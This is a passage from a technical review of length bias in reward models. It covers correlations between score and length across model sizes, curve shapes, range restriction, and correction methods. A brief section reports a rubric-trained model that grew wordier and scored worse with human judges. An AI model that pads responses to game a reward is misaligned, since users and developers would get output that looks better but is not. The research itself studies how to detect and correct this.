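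The pooled gap most likely comes mainly from differences between prompts. If the within-prompt values on RewardBench 2 resemble those on AlpacaEval, they can explain little of the 0.17 difference. The smaller model would then mainly be giving higher scores on prompts with long responses, which doesn't affect best-of-N selection. Pairwise training leaves each prompt's zero point arbitrary, so such a difference might not be a consistent effect of model size. This explanation is an inference from AlpacaEval to RewardBench 2, and computing within-prompt coefficients on RewardBench 2 would show whether it holds.

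The larger model may also add as many points for length as the smaller one. The correlation would still fall from 0.465 to 0.296 if everything else moved the larger model's score 1.7 times as much as it moved the smaller model's. The larger model's much higher accuracy suggests that something like this happened.

In the test that holds correctness fixed, the larger model was no less sensitive to length. When Fein and colleagues replaced concise correct solutions to their mathematics problems with wordy ones, the share that outscored an incorrect solution fell from 79.3% to 67.5% for the smaller model (11.8 points) and from 84.9% to 71.0% for the larger one (13.9 points). Both models penalised wordiness, and the larger one lost slightly more accuracy.

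### Length information inside the two networks

Fein and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell the wordy solutions from the concise ones using only the networks' internal states at the last token of each solution. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random wordy solution above a random concise one, was 1.000 for both models. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The classifier computes one weighted sum of the numbers in a state, which corresponds to a direction in the space of possible states. The researchers erased that direction from every state and trained a new classifier on what remained. Its AUC was 0.770 for the smaller model and 0.655 for the larger one. The researchers take this as a sign that the smaller model encodes length along several directions.

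This result isn't evidence that the smaller model's scores depend more on length. The score is usually a single weighted sum of the same numbers, so length information elsewhere in the state may not affect it. The result is more relevant to how easily a developer could remove the effect of length, but even for that purpose the difference between the models may not matter much. When the researchers removed one length direction before computing the scores, the accuracy lost on wordy solutions fell to about 3 points in both models.

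### Seven models on a test of style

Liu and colleagues trained Skywork-Reward-V2 models in several other sizes on the same 26 million pairs. They don't report how strongly the models' rewards correlate with length, but they do report accuracy on RM-Bench. In that benchmark, the right answer is longer or more formatted in Easy comparisons, and the wrong answer is in Hard ones.

A simple model can separate the effect of style from better judgement of content, which also narrows the gap between Easy and Hard. Suppose that in each comparison the right answer leads by q on average because of its content, that a more elaborate style adds b to whichever answer has it, and that the remaining variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then

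Easy accuracy = Φ(q + b)

Hard accuracy = Φ(q − b)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. The last two columns of the table solve these equations for each model.

| Base model | Easy | Hard | Gap in points | Content (q) | Style (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 90.3% | 54.8% | 35.5 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 93.0% | 59.7% | 33.3 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
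| Qwen3, 4 billion | 92.1% | 67.9% | 24.2 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 91.9% | 70.1% | 21.8 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 91.3% | 57.8% | 33.5 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 91.5% | 67.8% | 23.7 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 97.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 | 1.49 | 0.39 |

The gap shrinks with size in both families, as Liu and colleagues point out. The estimated effect of style also falls, but by less, about a quarter across the Qwen3 models and a third across the Llama models. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters has by far the smallest gap, mainly because it is much better at judging content. It also comes from a different Llama release than the two smaller models, so it differs from them in more than size.

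Style here includes formatting as well as length, so these figures make it likely, but not certain, that larger models in this series depend somewhat less on length.

Model size is a poor predictor of length dependence when comparing reward models trained in different ways. The INF reward model has 70 billion parameters, but its gap of 38.1 points is larger than the smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model's.

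### From 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tested a much wider range of sizes, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained reward models from Qwen2.5 language models, using about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers ranked by votes. They used the same learning rate and batch size for every model and made a single pass through the data.

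On held-out pairs, they measured dependence on length with the phi coefficient, which is the Pearson coefficient for two yes-or-no quantities. Here the quantities are which response the reward model scores higher and which response is longer. If the order of the two responses is random, then

phi = 2 × (share of pairs in which the longer response scores higher) − 1

A share of 65% therefore gives a phi of 0.30. Both responses answer the same question, so differences between prompts can't inflate the result.

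Phi tended to fall as the models grew and as they were trained on more data, but it always stayed above the phi for the human votes. The paper plots these values without listing them, but it reports that at one early point in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs whose chosen response was longer and 57% on the rest. If the longer response was the chosen one in about 60% of pairs, as in the Stack Exchange data that Singhal and colleagues used, the reward model would have scored the longer response higher in about 66% of pairs. Its phi would then be 0.33, compared with 0.20 for the votes.

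Accuracy then stayed roughly level on the first kind of pair and kept rising on the second. A reward model that predicted every vote correctly would have the same phi as the votes. Larger models made fewer mistakes on the held-out pairs, so we would expect their phi to decline toward the voters' value. This decline means that larger models added less preference for length beyond what was already in the labels. It doesn't suggest that size removes the preference that comes from the labels themselves.

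The difference also appeared in best-of-N selection. The researchers sampled 256 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter chat model and used reward models to pick the best one. On two sets of chat prompts, the 72-billion-parameter reward model picked shorter responses than the 7-billion-parameter one. This is the most direct evidence that a larger reward model can have a weaker preference for length among responses to the same prompt, although it compares only two models.

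Wang and colleagues also trained ordinary reward models of these two sizes on three public preference datasets and measured their accuracy with and without a correction for style. The correction adjusts the gap between two responses' scores by adding a weighted sum of their differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. The weights are fitted to the test labels. The table shows how many percentage points the correction added to accuracy on three tests that contain flawed but attractive responses.

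| Training data | Size | RM-Bench chat | OffsetBias | RewardBench Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7 billion | 26.4 | 15.1 | 18.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | 72 billion | 3.5 | 6.9 | 15.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 7 billion | 22.9 | 8.7 | 16.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 72 billion | 9.3 | 2.8 | 8.9 |
| RLHFlow | 7 billion | 25.2 | 9.9 | 15.5 |
| RLHFlow | 72 billion | 8.5 | 4.7 | 10.1 |

The correction helped the larger model less in all nine comparisons. On RM-Bench chat, the smaller models were right 52% to 57% of the time without the correction, barely better than guessing, and 78% to 82% of the time with it, close to the larger models' 80% to 86%. Style had apparently masked much of the smaller models' ability to judge content.

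Part of the difference arises simply because a more accurate model has fewer mistakes to correct. Also, on tests where the better response is usually shorter, such as Chat Hard, length itself helps identify the better response, so the correction would help even a reward model whose scores didn't depend on length. Still, the difference is consistent across three datasets, so model size probably has some effect.

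### Two older checks

Two earlier studies covered narrower ranges of model size and found little change. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had people edit summaries to improve them, then tested whether reward models preferred the edited versions. Other people made the same comparisons without knowing which version was edited.

| Judge | Prefers the edit when it is shorter | Prefers the edit when it is longer |
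|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | 63.6% | 86.8% |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion | 66.0% | 89.2% |
| People | 76.2% | 88.6% |

The larger model preferred both kinds of edit slightly more often, but the gap between the two columns was 23.2 points at both sizes. The gap for people was 12.4 points, so some of the models' gap may reflect better edits among the longer ones. The 10.8-point excess over the human gap did not shrink with a fivefold increase in model size.

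Singhal and colleagues tested whether their 7-billion-parameter reward models relied on length because they were too small. They trained new ones from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and found only marginal gains in accuracy, from 80% to 81.2% in one setting. They concluded that size was not the main bottleneck.

This check is weak evidence about length because the correlation at the larger size was not reported. Accuracy is not a reliable substitute, since in the same paper's random-pairing experiment the WebGPT correlation halved while accuracy rose by only one point. The switch from LLaMA to LLaMA-2 also changed both the base model and its size, and the parameter count less than doubled, which is a small increase compared with those in the other studies.

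### Size compared with the base model

A third Skywork-Reward-V2 model, built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, lets us compare the effect of size with that of the base model. The table's second column shows the effect of changing size within the Qwen3 family, and the third shows the effect of changing the family at the same size.

| Measure | Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion | From Qwen3 to Llama, both 8 billion |
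|---|---|---|
| Pooled Spearman, RewardBench 2 | 0.465 to 0.296 | 0.296 to 0.267 |
| Within-prompt Pearson, AlpacaEval | 0.088 to 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.134 |
| Within-prompt Pearson, GSM8K | −0.024 to −0.005 | −0.005 to 0.022 |
| Accuracy lost on wordy mathematics solutions | 11.8 to 13.9 points | 13.9 to 7.5 points |
| RM-Bench gap between Easy and Hard | 35.5 to 21.8 points | 21.8 to 10.5 points |

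Size affected the pooled correlation more than the base model did, and the two 8-billion-parameter models have overlapping confidence intervals for that correlation. Within prompts on AlpacaEval, changing the base model had three times the effect of a thirteenfold increase in size, and in the opposite direction. The Llama model has the lowest pooled correlation of the three models but the highest within-prompt correlation, so the model that depends least on length differs between the two measures.

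The coefficients in this table come from three reward models, with one published version of each. Two sizes are too few to show a trend, and it is unclear whether a gap as small as 0.02 would reappear if the models were retrained. The intermediate Skywork sizes are public, so scoring the same responses with them would extend the comparison to four Qwen3 models and three Llama models.

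## How the relation changes with the length of the responses

In reward models trained on Anthropic HH, scores apparently rise steeply with length among short responses and much less among longer ones. A single coefficient would describe the relation well only if 50 more tokens had about the same effect on a 40-token reply as on a 400-token one.

### Why one number can misdescribe a curve

Suppose a reward model's average score rises by 1 point between 0 and 100 tokens and then stays level up to 300 tokens. Everything else about the responses scatters the scores around this line with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the lengths are spread evenly over the range, the results are:

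| Responses | Pearson | Slope of best straight line, points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 tokens | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 100 to 300 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| All | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The overall coefficient of 0.54 describes neither group, and the overall slope is also misleading. Subtracting 0.26 points per 100 tokens from every score would bring the overall correlation to zero. But scores would still rise by 0.74 points per 100 tokens among short responses, and would now fall by 0.26 points per 100 tokens among responses beyond 100 tokens. The corrected model would therefore favour responses of about 100 tokens.

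Using Spearman correlation wouldn't solve the problem, because the relation is absent in one range, not merely curved. If scores rose to a peak and then fell by the same amount, both coefficients could be zero even though the scores depended heavily on length.

### The curve for Anthropic HH

Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve of score against length for the reward models they built on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. They trained a second, small network, with about 6,400 parameters, to predict the reward model's score from the token count alone, so it predicts the same score for every 80-token response.

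The network was trained to maximize the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual scores. It can learn a curved relation if that raises the correlation. In theory, the correlation is highest when the network predicts the average score of the responses at each length. Rescaling the predictions doesn't change the correlation, so the result shows the shape of the relation but not how many points each token adds.

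Below about 100 tokens, the fitted curve rises almost in a straight line. Above that it flattens, and in some cases it dips slightly.

In a 2025 preprint of the same work, Zhao and colleagues described three phases instead of two. Scores rose almost linearly up to 100 tokens, then more slowly and unevenly up to 200. Beyond that, the relation was "statistically indistinguishable from noise". The preprint used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model rather than Gemma, and its fitting objective also penalised the squared error of the predictions.

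Both versions show the bend near 100 tokens, so it is fairly credible. They differ for the longest responses, where there is little data. Helpfulness responses in HH average 95 tokens, and the published plots of the curve stop at 300. A flexible network can easily produce a small dip where it has few examples, so the dip is weak evidence that these reward models penalise long answers.

The curve also pools responses to many prompts, so differences between prompts may explain part of its steep start. Fitting the curve to the score gap within each preference pair would avoid this.

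Other work supports a smooth relation, but not always one that bends. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024), which scores partly written responses to guide a language model as it writes, reports a clear linear relation between length and reward. But its data include these partial responses, and a reward model should score half an answer below the whole answer, so the relation reflects completeness as well as length.

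The AllenAI reward model shows a different pattern. When Fein and colleagues removed the length direction from its internal states, its scores changed by less than 10% for shorter responses but by up to 20% for long ones. The pooled Spearman coefficient on RewardBench 2 rose from 0.369 to 0.441, which suggests that the removed direction had been lowering the scores of long responses. The percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on the model's arbitrary zero point.

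### Does the bend matter for corrections?

Zhao and colleagues used their curve to retrain the reward models and compared the results with a simpler correction that subtracts a fixed amount per token. The table gives accuracy on the HH test pairs, split by whether the chosen response is the longer or shorter one.

| Model | Correction | Chosen longer | Chosen shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
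| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma2-9B | None | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | Fixed penalty | 79.4% | 51.8% | 67.3% |
| Gemma2-9B | Fitted curve | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

Overall accuracy does not show these changes. For Qwen, the 7.1-point loss on pairs whose chosen response is longer nearly cancels out the 8.8-point gain on the less common pairs whose chosen response is shorter.

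The two corrected Gemma models are both right on 67.3% of all pairs, but the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of pair is 28 points with the fixed penalty and 3 points with the fitted curve.

This doesn't prove that the correction has to follow the bend, because the methods also differ in other ways. The fixed penalty only adjusts the scores, whereas the other method retrains the reward model. In a fairer comparison, Zhao and colleagues kept their retraining method and changed only the shape that the small network could fit. They used each Qwen reward model to pick the best of eight responses. GPT-4 then compared the picks with a reference model's responses to give a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for response length.

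| Shape of the correction | Length-controlled win rate | Average length of picks, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 638 |
| Straight line | 71.7% | 501 |
| Polynomial | 67.1% | 722 |
| Small network | 72.6% | 543 |

The paper gives the win rate without correction as 68.3% in another table. With either figure, a straight line achieves roughly three-quarters of the improvement. It falls short by 0.9 points, which is less than the chance error of about 1.6 points in a win rate over 805 prompts, although the comparison is somewhat more precise than that because every method used the same prompts. The polynomial did worse than no correction, so a more flexible shape is not always better.

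The straight line also led to the shortest picks, as expected if it overcorrects long responses. Compared with the fitted curve, the method from *ODIN*, which removes only a linear relation with length, shifted the picks toward medium-length responses rather than short ones. This also fits the worked example.

Huang and colleagues estimated the average score at each length without training a network. They fitted a short straight line through the scores of the responses nearest to that length, giving the closest ones the most weight. The estimates form a smooth curve, which they subtracted from the scores. Lamparth and colleagues describe length bias as smooth and stable enough across model families for this kind of correction.

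The amount of detail in the curve made little difference. When Huang and colleagues varied the share of responses used to fit each short line from 10% to 100%, the average gain on RewardBench stayed between 2.7 and 3.0 points. Even a real bend in the curve may therefore have little effect on a correction, at least for the responses in these tests.

### How a narrow range lowers the coefficient

A correlation can also change with length when the underlying relation is linear. A narrower spread of lengths lowers the coefficient even if the slope stays the same, which statisticians call range restriction. The token limit on the Stack Exchange responses was one likely example.

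The size of the effect follows from splitting the variation in scores into two parts. Scale the scores so that their variance is 1. If the correlation is r, length accounts for r² of this variance and everything else for 1 − r². Now let u be the new standard deviation of length divided by the old one. The part due to length becomes r²u², and the rest stays at 1 − r². The new correlation is

r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

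With r = 0.6 and u = 0.5, the numerator is 0.3 and the denominator is √0.73, or about 0.85, so r' is about 0.35. This is over 40% lower than r. The table gives other values.

| Spread of lengths compared with the original | Original r = 0.3 | Original r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as wide | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Unchanged | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Half | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| A quarter | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The formula assumes that the relation is linear, that the scores scatter equally at every length, and that the researcher selects responses by length alone. The HH curve is not linear. Restricting HH responses to those under 100 tokens could even raise the coefficient, as in the worked example, because it removes the flat part.

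People also rarely select responses by length alone. A benchmark designer picks them by quality, and a developer who keeps the best and worst of several samples picks them by score. Two test sets usually differ in their prompts as well. The formula can show how much the spread of lengths might affect a correlation, but it can't convert one published coefficient into another.

A slope, the number of points that a model adds per 100 tokens, avoids part of this problem because under the same assumptions it doesn't depend on the spread of lengths. Slopes from different reward models are in different units, but dividing each by the scatter of scores at a given length would make them roughly comparable. Reporting such a slope for several length ranges would show the shape and strength of the relation.

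### How much the test sets differ in spread

Huang and colleagues measured the difference in length between the two responses in each pair. In RewardBench, 60% of pairs differ by less than 600 characters, or about 150 tokens. In their AlpacaEval data, which pairs answers from different chatbots, the share is about 40% or slightly less. It is about 80% for pairs sampled from a single model, either Llama 3 or Gemma 2, on UltraFeedback prompts.

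These shares allow a rough estimate of the effect on the within-prompt correlation. If the gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation can be calculated from each share. The last column applies the formula to a hypothetical reward model with a correlation of 0.50 on the AlpacaEval pairs.

| Pairs | Share with a gap under 600 characters | Implied standard deviation of the gap | Correlation |
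|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, different chatbots | about 40% | 1,140 characters | 0.50 |
| RewardBench | 60% | 710 characters | 0.34 |
| Samples from one model | about 80% | 470 characters | 0.23 |

Real gaps probably include more extreme values than a bell curve does, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the change in the spread of lengths alone could plausibly halve a coefficient when a researcher switches from comparing responses from different chatbots to comparing samples from one model. This may be one reason the within-prompt coefficients for released models are so small, since most of those coefficients come from samples of one model.

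The gaps in length also affect how well a fixed penalty works. Huang and colleagues tried subtracting 0.001 points per character. For two responses that differ by 600 characters, this changes the difference in their scores by 0.6 points, enough to raise the predicted chance that the shorter one is preferred from 50% to 65%. The penalty helped on RewardBench but was less reliable on AlpacaEval, where it worsened the chatbot rankings for one of eight reward models. They attributed this to the wider gaps in length.

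### Responses of about 1,300 tokens

The flattening at 100 tokens is unlikely to be a general feature of reward models. If it were, scores would be almost uncorrelated with length among much longer responses. The candidate responses in *PIKA* average about 1,300 tokens, yet the pooled correlation is 0.31 and the estimated within-prompt correlation is about 0.28.

Accounting for range restriction makes the contrast sharper. The lengths of the *PIKA* candidates for a given prompt seem to vary by only about 11% of their average. If they varied twice as much and the slope stayed the same, the formula would give a within-prompt correlation of 0.50.

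The two results may differ because the reward models were trained on different data. HH contains few responses above 200 tokens, so a reward model trained on it has few examples of what makes a 1,000-token answer better than an 800-token one. The Skywork model that *PIKA* apparently used was trained on a much larger and more varied collection. The multi-part prompts in *PIKA* may also contribute to the difference. Fitting the same kind of curve to the Skywork model's scores, over responses from 20 to 2,000 tokens, would show whether and where its curve bends.

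In contrast, one result from Zhao and colleagues suggests that the relation is weaker for longer responses. They repeated their method on RLHFlow, a mixture of eight preference datasets, and again picked the best of eight responses. The ordinary model's picks averaged 1,627 characters, or roughly 400 tokens, and the correction shortened them by only 2%, compared with 15% in the HH experiment. A less biased dataset or candidates of more similar length could also explain this difference.

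### Responses of several thousand tokens

Published coefficients relating reward to length are hard to find for ordinary reward models on responses of several thousand tokens, and the closest studies measure something else. Such responses include reasoning traces, the long step-by-step working that many current models write before they answer.

*Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on long texts. Gemini 2.5 wrote the longest ones because most language models struggled to write more than 1,000 tokens on request. The paper found that reward models do significantly worse on long-form text than their high overall performance suggests, and that different models show distinct trends as responses get longer. These trends make it risky to extend a curve fitted to short responses, though they are not correlations between score and length. *LongRM* (2025) also covers long inputs, but it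 varies the length of the documents supplied with the question, not the length of the response.

*LaSeR* (2025) has the closest result for reasoning traces. It studied 32 attempts by one model at a single problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The score was an implicit reward, which requires no separate reward model. It is the log probability that the trained language model gives to the text, minus the log probability that the model gave to it before training. In all 32 attempts this score rose with the number of tokens, and longer attempts tended to finish with higher scores.

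This result is weak evidence about ordinary reward models, because an implicit reward is a sum over tokens. When the trained model writes the text, the expected contribution of each token is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The total therefore tends to grow with the length of the text, whether or not the reasoning is good. An ordinary reward model computes one score at the end and has no such built-in tendency. *LaSeR* also notes that wrong solutions to reasoning problems are generally longer than right ones, so a score that grows with length is a poor guide to correctness.

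The correlation between implicit rewards and length can also depend on which responses are scored. According to Lamparth and colleagues, earlier research on a common training method found only a weak correlation on data like the training pairs, but a substantial one on responses the trained model wrote.

*CoLD* (2025) corrects for length in process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution separately. It combines a small network, which learns how wordy phrasing raises the score, with a fixed penalty per token. The penalty is needed because the network may become unstable or stop responding to length when a step is much longer than those it was trained on. A curve fitted on HH could fail in the same way on a reasoning trace of 5,000 tokens.

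## How much of the correlation is error

Scores may rise with length because the reward model responds to the fuller content of longer answers or because it adds points for length itself. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing length and content separately. Padding a response should raise its score only if the model rewards length itself. Removing the correlation should make the model worse at picking good responses if it was rewarding content, but should have little effect if it was rewarding length. One reward model can do both, in proportions that vary with the prompt.

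### Making correct answers longer

Fein and colleagues ran such a test with the concise and wordy mathematics solutions introduced earlier. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model attempt each GSM8K problem 100 times, checked the answers, and kept one incorrect solution (184 words on average) and one correct solution (171 words on average). The same model then wrote the wordy version of the correct solution, which averaged 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

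| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Wordy correct solution | Effect of wordiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +0.99 |
| AllenAI, Llama, 8 billion parameters | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.73 |
| Skywork, Qwen, 8 billion | 84.9% | 71.0% | −0.48 |
| Skywork, Qwen, 0.6 billion | 79.3% | 67.5% | −0.36 |
| Skywork, Llama, 8 billion | 75.2% | 67.7% | −0.22 |

The last column gives the shift in the average score gap, in standard deviations, that would produce the change in accuracy, assuming the gaps follow a bell curve with the same spread in both comparisons.

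DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length. Its accuracy of 83.7% therefore reflects a preference for longer text. If the researchers had padded the incorrect solutions instead, its accuracy would presumably have been only about 16%.

All four newer models lost accuracy. The AllenAI model lost the most and ended up only slightly better than a coin toss. This is also a length bias by Fein and colleagues' definition, but in the opposite direction.

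### Why a model that penalises padding can have a positive correlation

The AllenAI model's pooled correlation on RewardBench 2 is 0.37, which seems to contradict its result on wordy solutions. The results differ partly because the pooled correlation includes differences between prompts, whereas the mathematics test compares solutions to the same problem.

The other part is that ordinary responses differ in content as well as padding. Suppose the length of a response is the sum of an informative part I and a padded part P, which vary independently. The reward model adds a points for each informative word and subtracts c points for each word of padding. Then

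covariance of score and length = a × (variance of I) − c × (variance of P)

If the reward model penalises a word of padding as heavily as it rewards an informative word (a = c), longer responses can still tend to score higher. For example, when the informative part has a standard deviation of 100 words and the padding has one of 50, the correlation between score and length is 0.6. Rewriting a solution at greater length mostly changes P, so the resulting change in score mostly reflects the penalty.

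Fein and colleagues' method for removing the effect of wordiness shows how much this effect contributes to the pooled correlation. They averaged a reward model's internal states over the wordy solutions, did the same for the concise ones, and took the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from every internal state h before the model computed its score:

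new h = h − (p·h)p

The product p·h measures how far the state h lies along the direction p. If the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with weights w, removing the direction changes the score by −(p·h)(w·p). The change is large only if the network represents the response as wordy and the score depends on that direction.

| Reward model | Wordy solution, direction removed | Pooled Spearman, RewardBench 2, before | After |
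|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 46.6% | 0.611 | 0.067 |
| AllenAI, Llama | 75.5% | 0.369 | 0.441 |
| Skywork, Qwen, 8 billion | 81.4% | 0.296 | 0.305 |
| Skywork, Qwen, 0.6 billion | 75.9% | 0.465 | 0.496 |
| Skywork, Llama | 69.8% | 0.267 | 0.305 |

DeBERTa's correlation with response length was almost entirely error. Nearly all of it disappeared, and although the model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 2.2 points, that accuracy was already close to chance and had little room to fall.

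The newer models' correlations stayed about the same or rose, so their positive pooled values must come from something other than higher scores for this kind of wordiness, such as differences between prompts or the content of the longer responses. Fein and colleagues estimated the direction only from the mathematics solutions, so length effects that don't appear in those solutions could also contribute.

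### Is a padded solution a fair test?

The rewritten solutions contain more than filler, since the instruction to the language model included "Add more explanation, detail each step thoroughly, and include additional context." A child learning arithmetic might prefer the added detail, while an adult might find 477 words tiresome. The test allows for both preferences because it compares each of the two correct solutions only with an incorrect one.

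More seriously, rewriting could introduce mistakes. The paper describes checking the original solutions but not the rewritten ones. If many rewrites contained errors, the newer models' lower scores for them would be justified.

The removal experiment suggests that this is not the main explanation. Removing the wordiness direction raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on wordy solutions by 19 points but hardly changed its accuracy on concise ones (81.2% to 81.9%). The model evidently doesn't use that direction to distinguish correct from incorrect ordinary solutions, so most of the penalty was probably for the style of the rewrites.

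Style covers more than length, however. For GSM8K solutions sampled from a language model in the usual way, the AllenAI model's scores had a within-prompt correlation with length of +0.03. It did not penalise solutions that happened to be longer, though it did penalise rewrites almost three times as long. The 25-point loss may therefore be a poor guide to best-of-N selection, where candidates differ much less.

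The test also lacks a reversed version, in which the incorrect solution is the wordy one. A reward model that penalises wordiness should do better on that version, and averaging the two results would give its accuracy when length is unrelated to correctness. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure for open-ended questions, which have no answer key.

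### When extra length carries information

For open-ended questions, researchers have tried to vary the amount of information instead. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) studied language models that compare pairs of answers, and split an answer's win rate into two components. The first, desirability, covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic content. The second, information mass, is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length.

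Hu and colleagues varied these components by giving language models different instructions for answering. In the 2024 version of *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, one instruction was to write a verbose response full of trivial information and tangential anecdotes, and another was to explore the core issues in depth. They found that length affected the judges' preferences through information mass. To correct for this, they propose comparing each answer with a reference answer in the same length range.

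Lamparth and colleagues cite this work as evidence that part of the reward–length correlation reflects real informativeness. That is plausible, but the experiments tested language models acting as judges, so applying the results to reward models is an extrapolation.

More information is also not always better. A tangential anecdote, for example, adds information the reader didn't ask for. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to satisfy a scoring rubric, and its responses grew longer. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight. Judges who did not use the rubric rated the trained model higher than the original only on completeness, by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale. They rated it lower on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. This was a single training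 run, but it shows that a score can track real content and still reward too much of it.

### When the prompt calls for a longer answer

Whether a response gives too much information depends on the question. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) expect users to want detail when they ask "Explain to me like I'm five", but consider a direct answer enough for a question about what makes garlic spicy. They argue that corrections that suppress length equally for all prompts make reward models less accurate.

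They trained reward models from Vicuna-7B on WebGPT, with and without two such corrections: length balancing and the method from *ODIN*. Their own method also gives the network separate outputs for quality and length, but adds a third output that reads the prompt and decides how much length should count:

score = quality + (weight for this prompt) × (length score)

The table gives error rates separately for "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" pairs. The last column estimates how often each model scored the longer response higher, assuming the chosen response is longer in 55.7% of test pairs, as in the WebGPT data described earlier.

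| Reward model | Spearman | Accuracy | Errors, length-sensitive | Errors, length-neutral | Longer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.51 | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 73% |
| Length balancing | −0.11 | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 48% |
| *ODIN* method | −0.07 | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 48% |
| Prompt-dependent | −0.02 | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 59% |

Both uniform corrections more than doubled the error rate on length-sensitive pairs, but this isn't strong evidence that they harm performance on prompts that call for detail. Bu and colleagues sorted pairs by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, not by what readers want, and the length-sensitive pairs appear to be those in which annotators chose the longer response. Any correction that makes a reward model favour longer responses less often will tend to increase errors on such pairs, whatever the prompt.

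Overall accuracy is better evidence, and the uniform corrections lowered it by 3.2 and 4.3 points. It fell by 8.9 points when Singhal and colleagues balanced the same dataset and used a different base model, so the size of the loss depends on the setup. The prompt-dependent model was 1 point more accurate than the uncorrected one, but that gain could easily be chance in a test with one or two thousand pairs.

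The last column allows a rough estimate of how much of the preference for length is excessive. The uncorrected model scored the longer response higher in 73% of pairs, 23 points above an even split. The annotators' own preference for longer responses accounts for about 6 of those points, and the other 17 are excess. Even the 6 points may include some error, since annotators can also mistake length for quality. The uniform corrections removed both the excess and the preference that the annotators shared.

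Bu and colleagues tested the role of prompts more directly on four Reddit forums from SHP, covering academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They lengthened one response in each pair and shortened the other, then swapped the treatments. The difference in a reward model's accuracy between the two versions measures how much its choices depend on length. They compared this with the correlation between length and human ratings in each forum. The uncorrected model depended heavily on length in every forum, and the *ODIN* model much less. The prompt-dependent model came closest to matching how the human correlation varied between forums. Four forums are a small sample, but here the measure of what people want is separate from the test pairs.

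The researchers also trained a chatbot with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the chatbot trained on uncorrected scores. For the length-sensitive data, the chatbot trained with length balancing won 20% of comparisons and lost 56%, while the prompt-dependent one won 40% and lost 30%. The length-balanced chatbot may have lost partly because its answers became so short, averaging 125 tokens compared with 261 for the uncorrected chatbot. Bu and colleagues add that in preliminary experiments, not all models and datasets showed a problem with length.

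### Subtracting the average score at each length

Huang and colleagues take the opposite approach and remove the whole relation between score and length. They estimate the average score at each length by local regression and subtract it. They assume that a score is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length. They also assume that, among pairs with any two given lengths, the longer and shorter responses are equally good on average. If longer responses are better, the method treats their advantage as bias and removes it.

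A simple model shows what this could cost. Take the unbiased reward model from the earlier formula, where a is the correlation between scores and true quality and q is the correlation between quality and length. After the subtraction,

correlation with quality = a(1 − q²) / √(1 − a²q²)

If a is 0.8 and q is 0.3, the correlation with quality falls from 0.80 to 0.75. By the bell-curve conversion, accuracy in ranking pairs falls from about 80% to 77%. If q is 0.5, accuracy falls to about 73%. The loss is modest when length is only weakly correlated with quality, but it grows quickly as that correlation strengthens.

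On RewardBench, the local regression correction reduced the average size of the correlation across 33 reward models from 0.293 to 0.023, whereas a fixed penalty per character reduced it only to 0.209. Average accuracy rose by 2.93 points with local regression alone and by 3.11 points with the fixed penalty applied first. The difference between these gains is probably not meaningful, because the fixed penalty subtracts a straight line, which local regression in theory adjusts for. With local regression alone, accuracy fell for five of the 33 models, by about 1 point at most.

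The gains are evidence that much of the correlation on this benchmark was error. But RewardBench favours the method, because its better responses tend to be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues report that subtracting about 1.4 times the estimated length effect gave the best RewardBench result. If the method had only removed the bias, the best multiple should have been close to 1, so the higher value suggests that part of the gain comes from favouring shorter responses.

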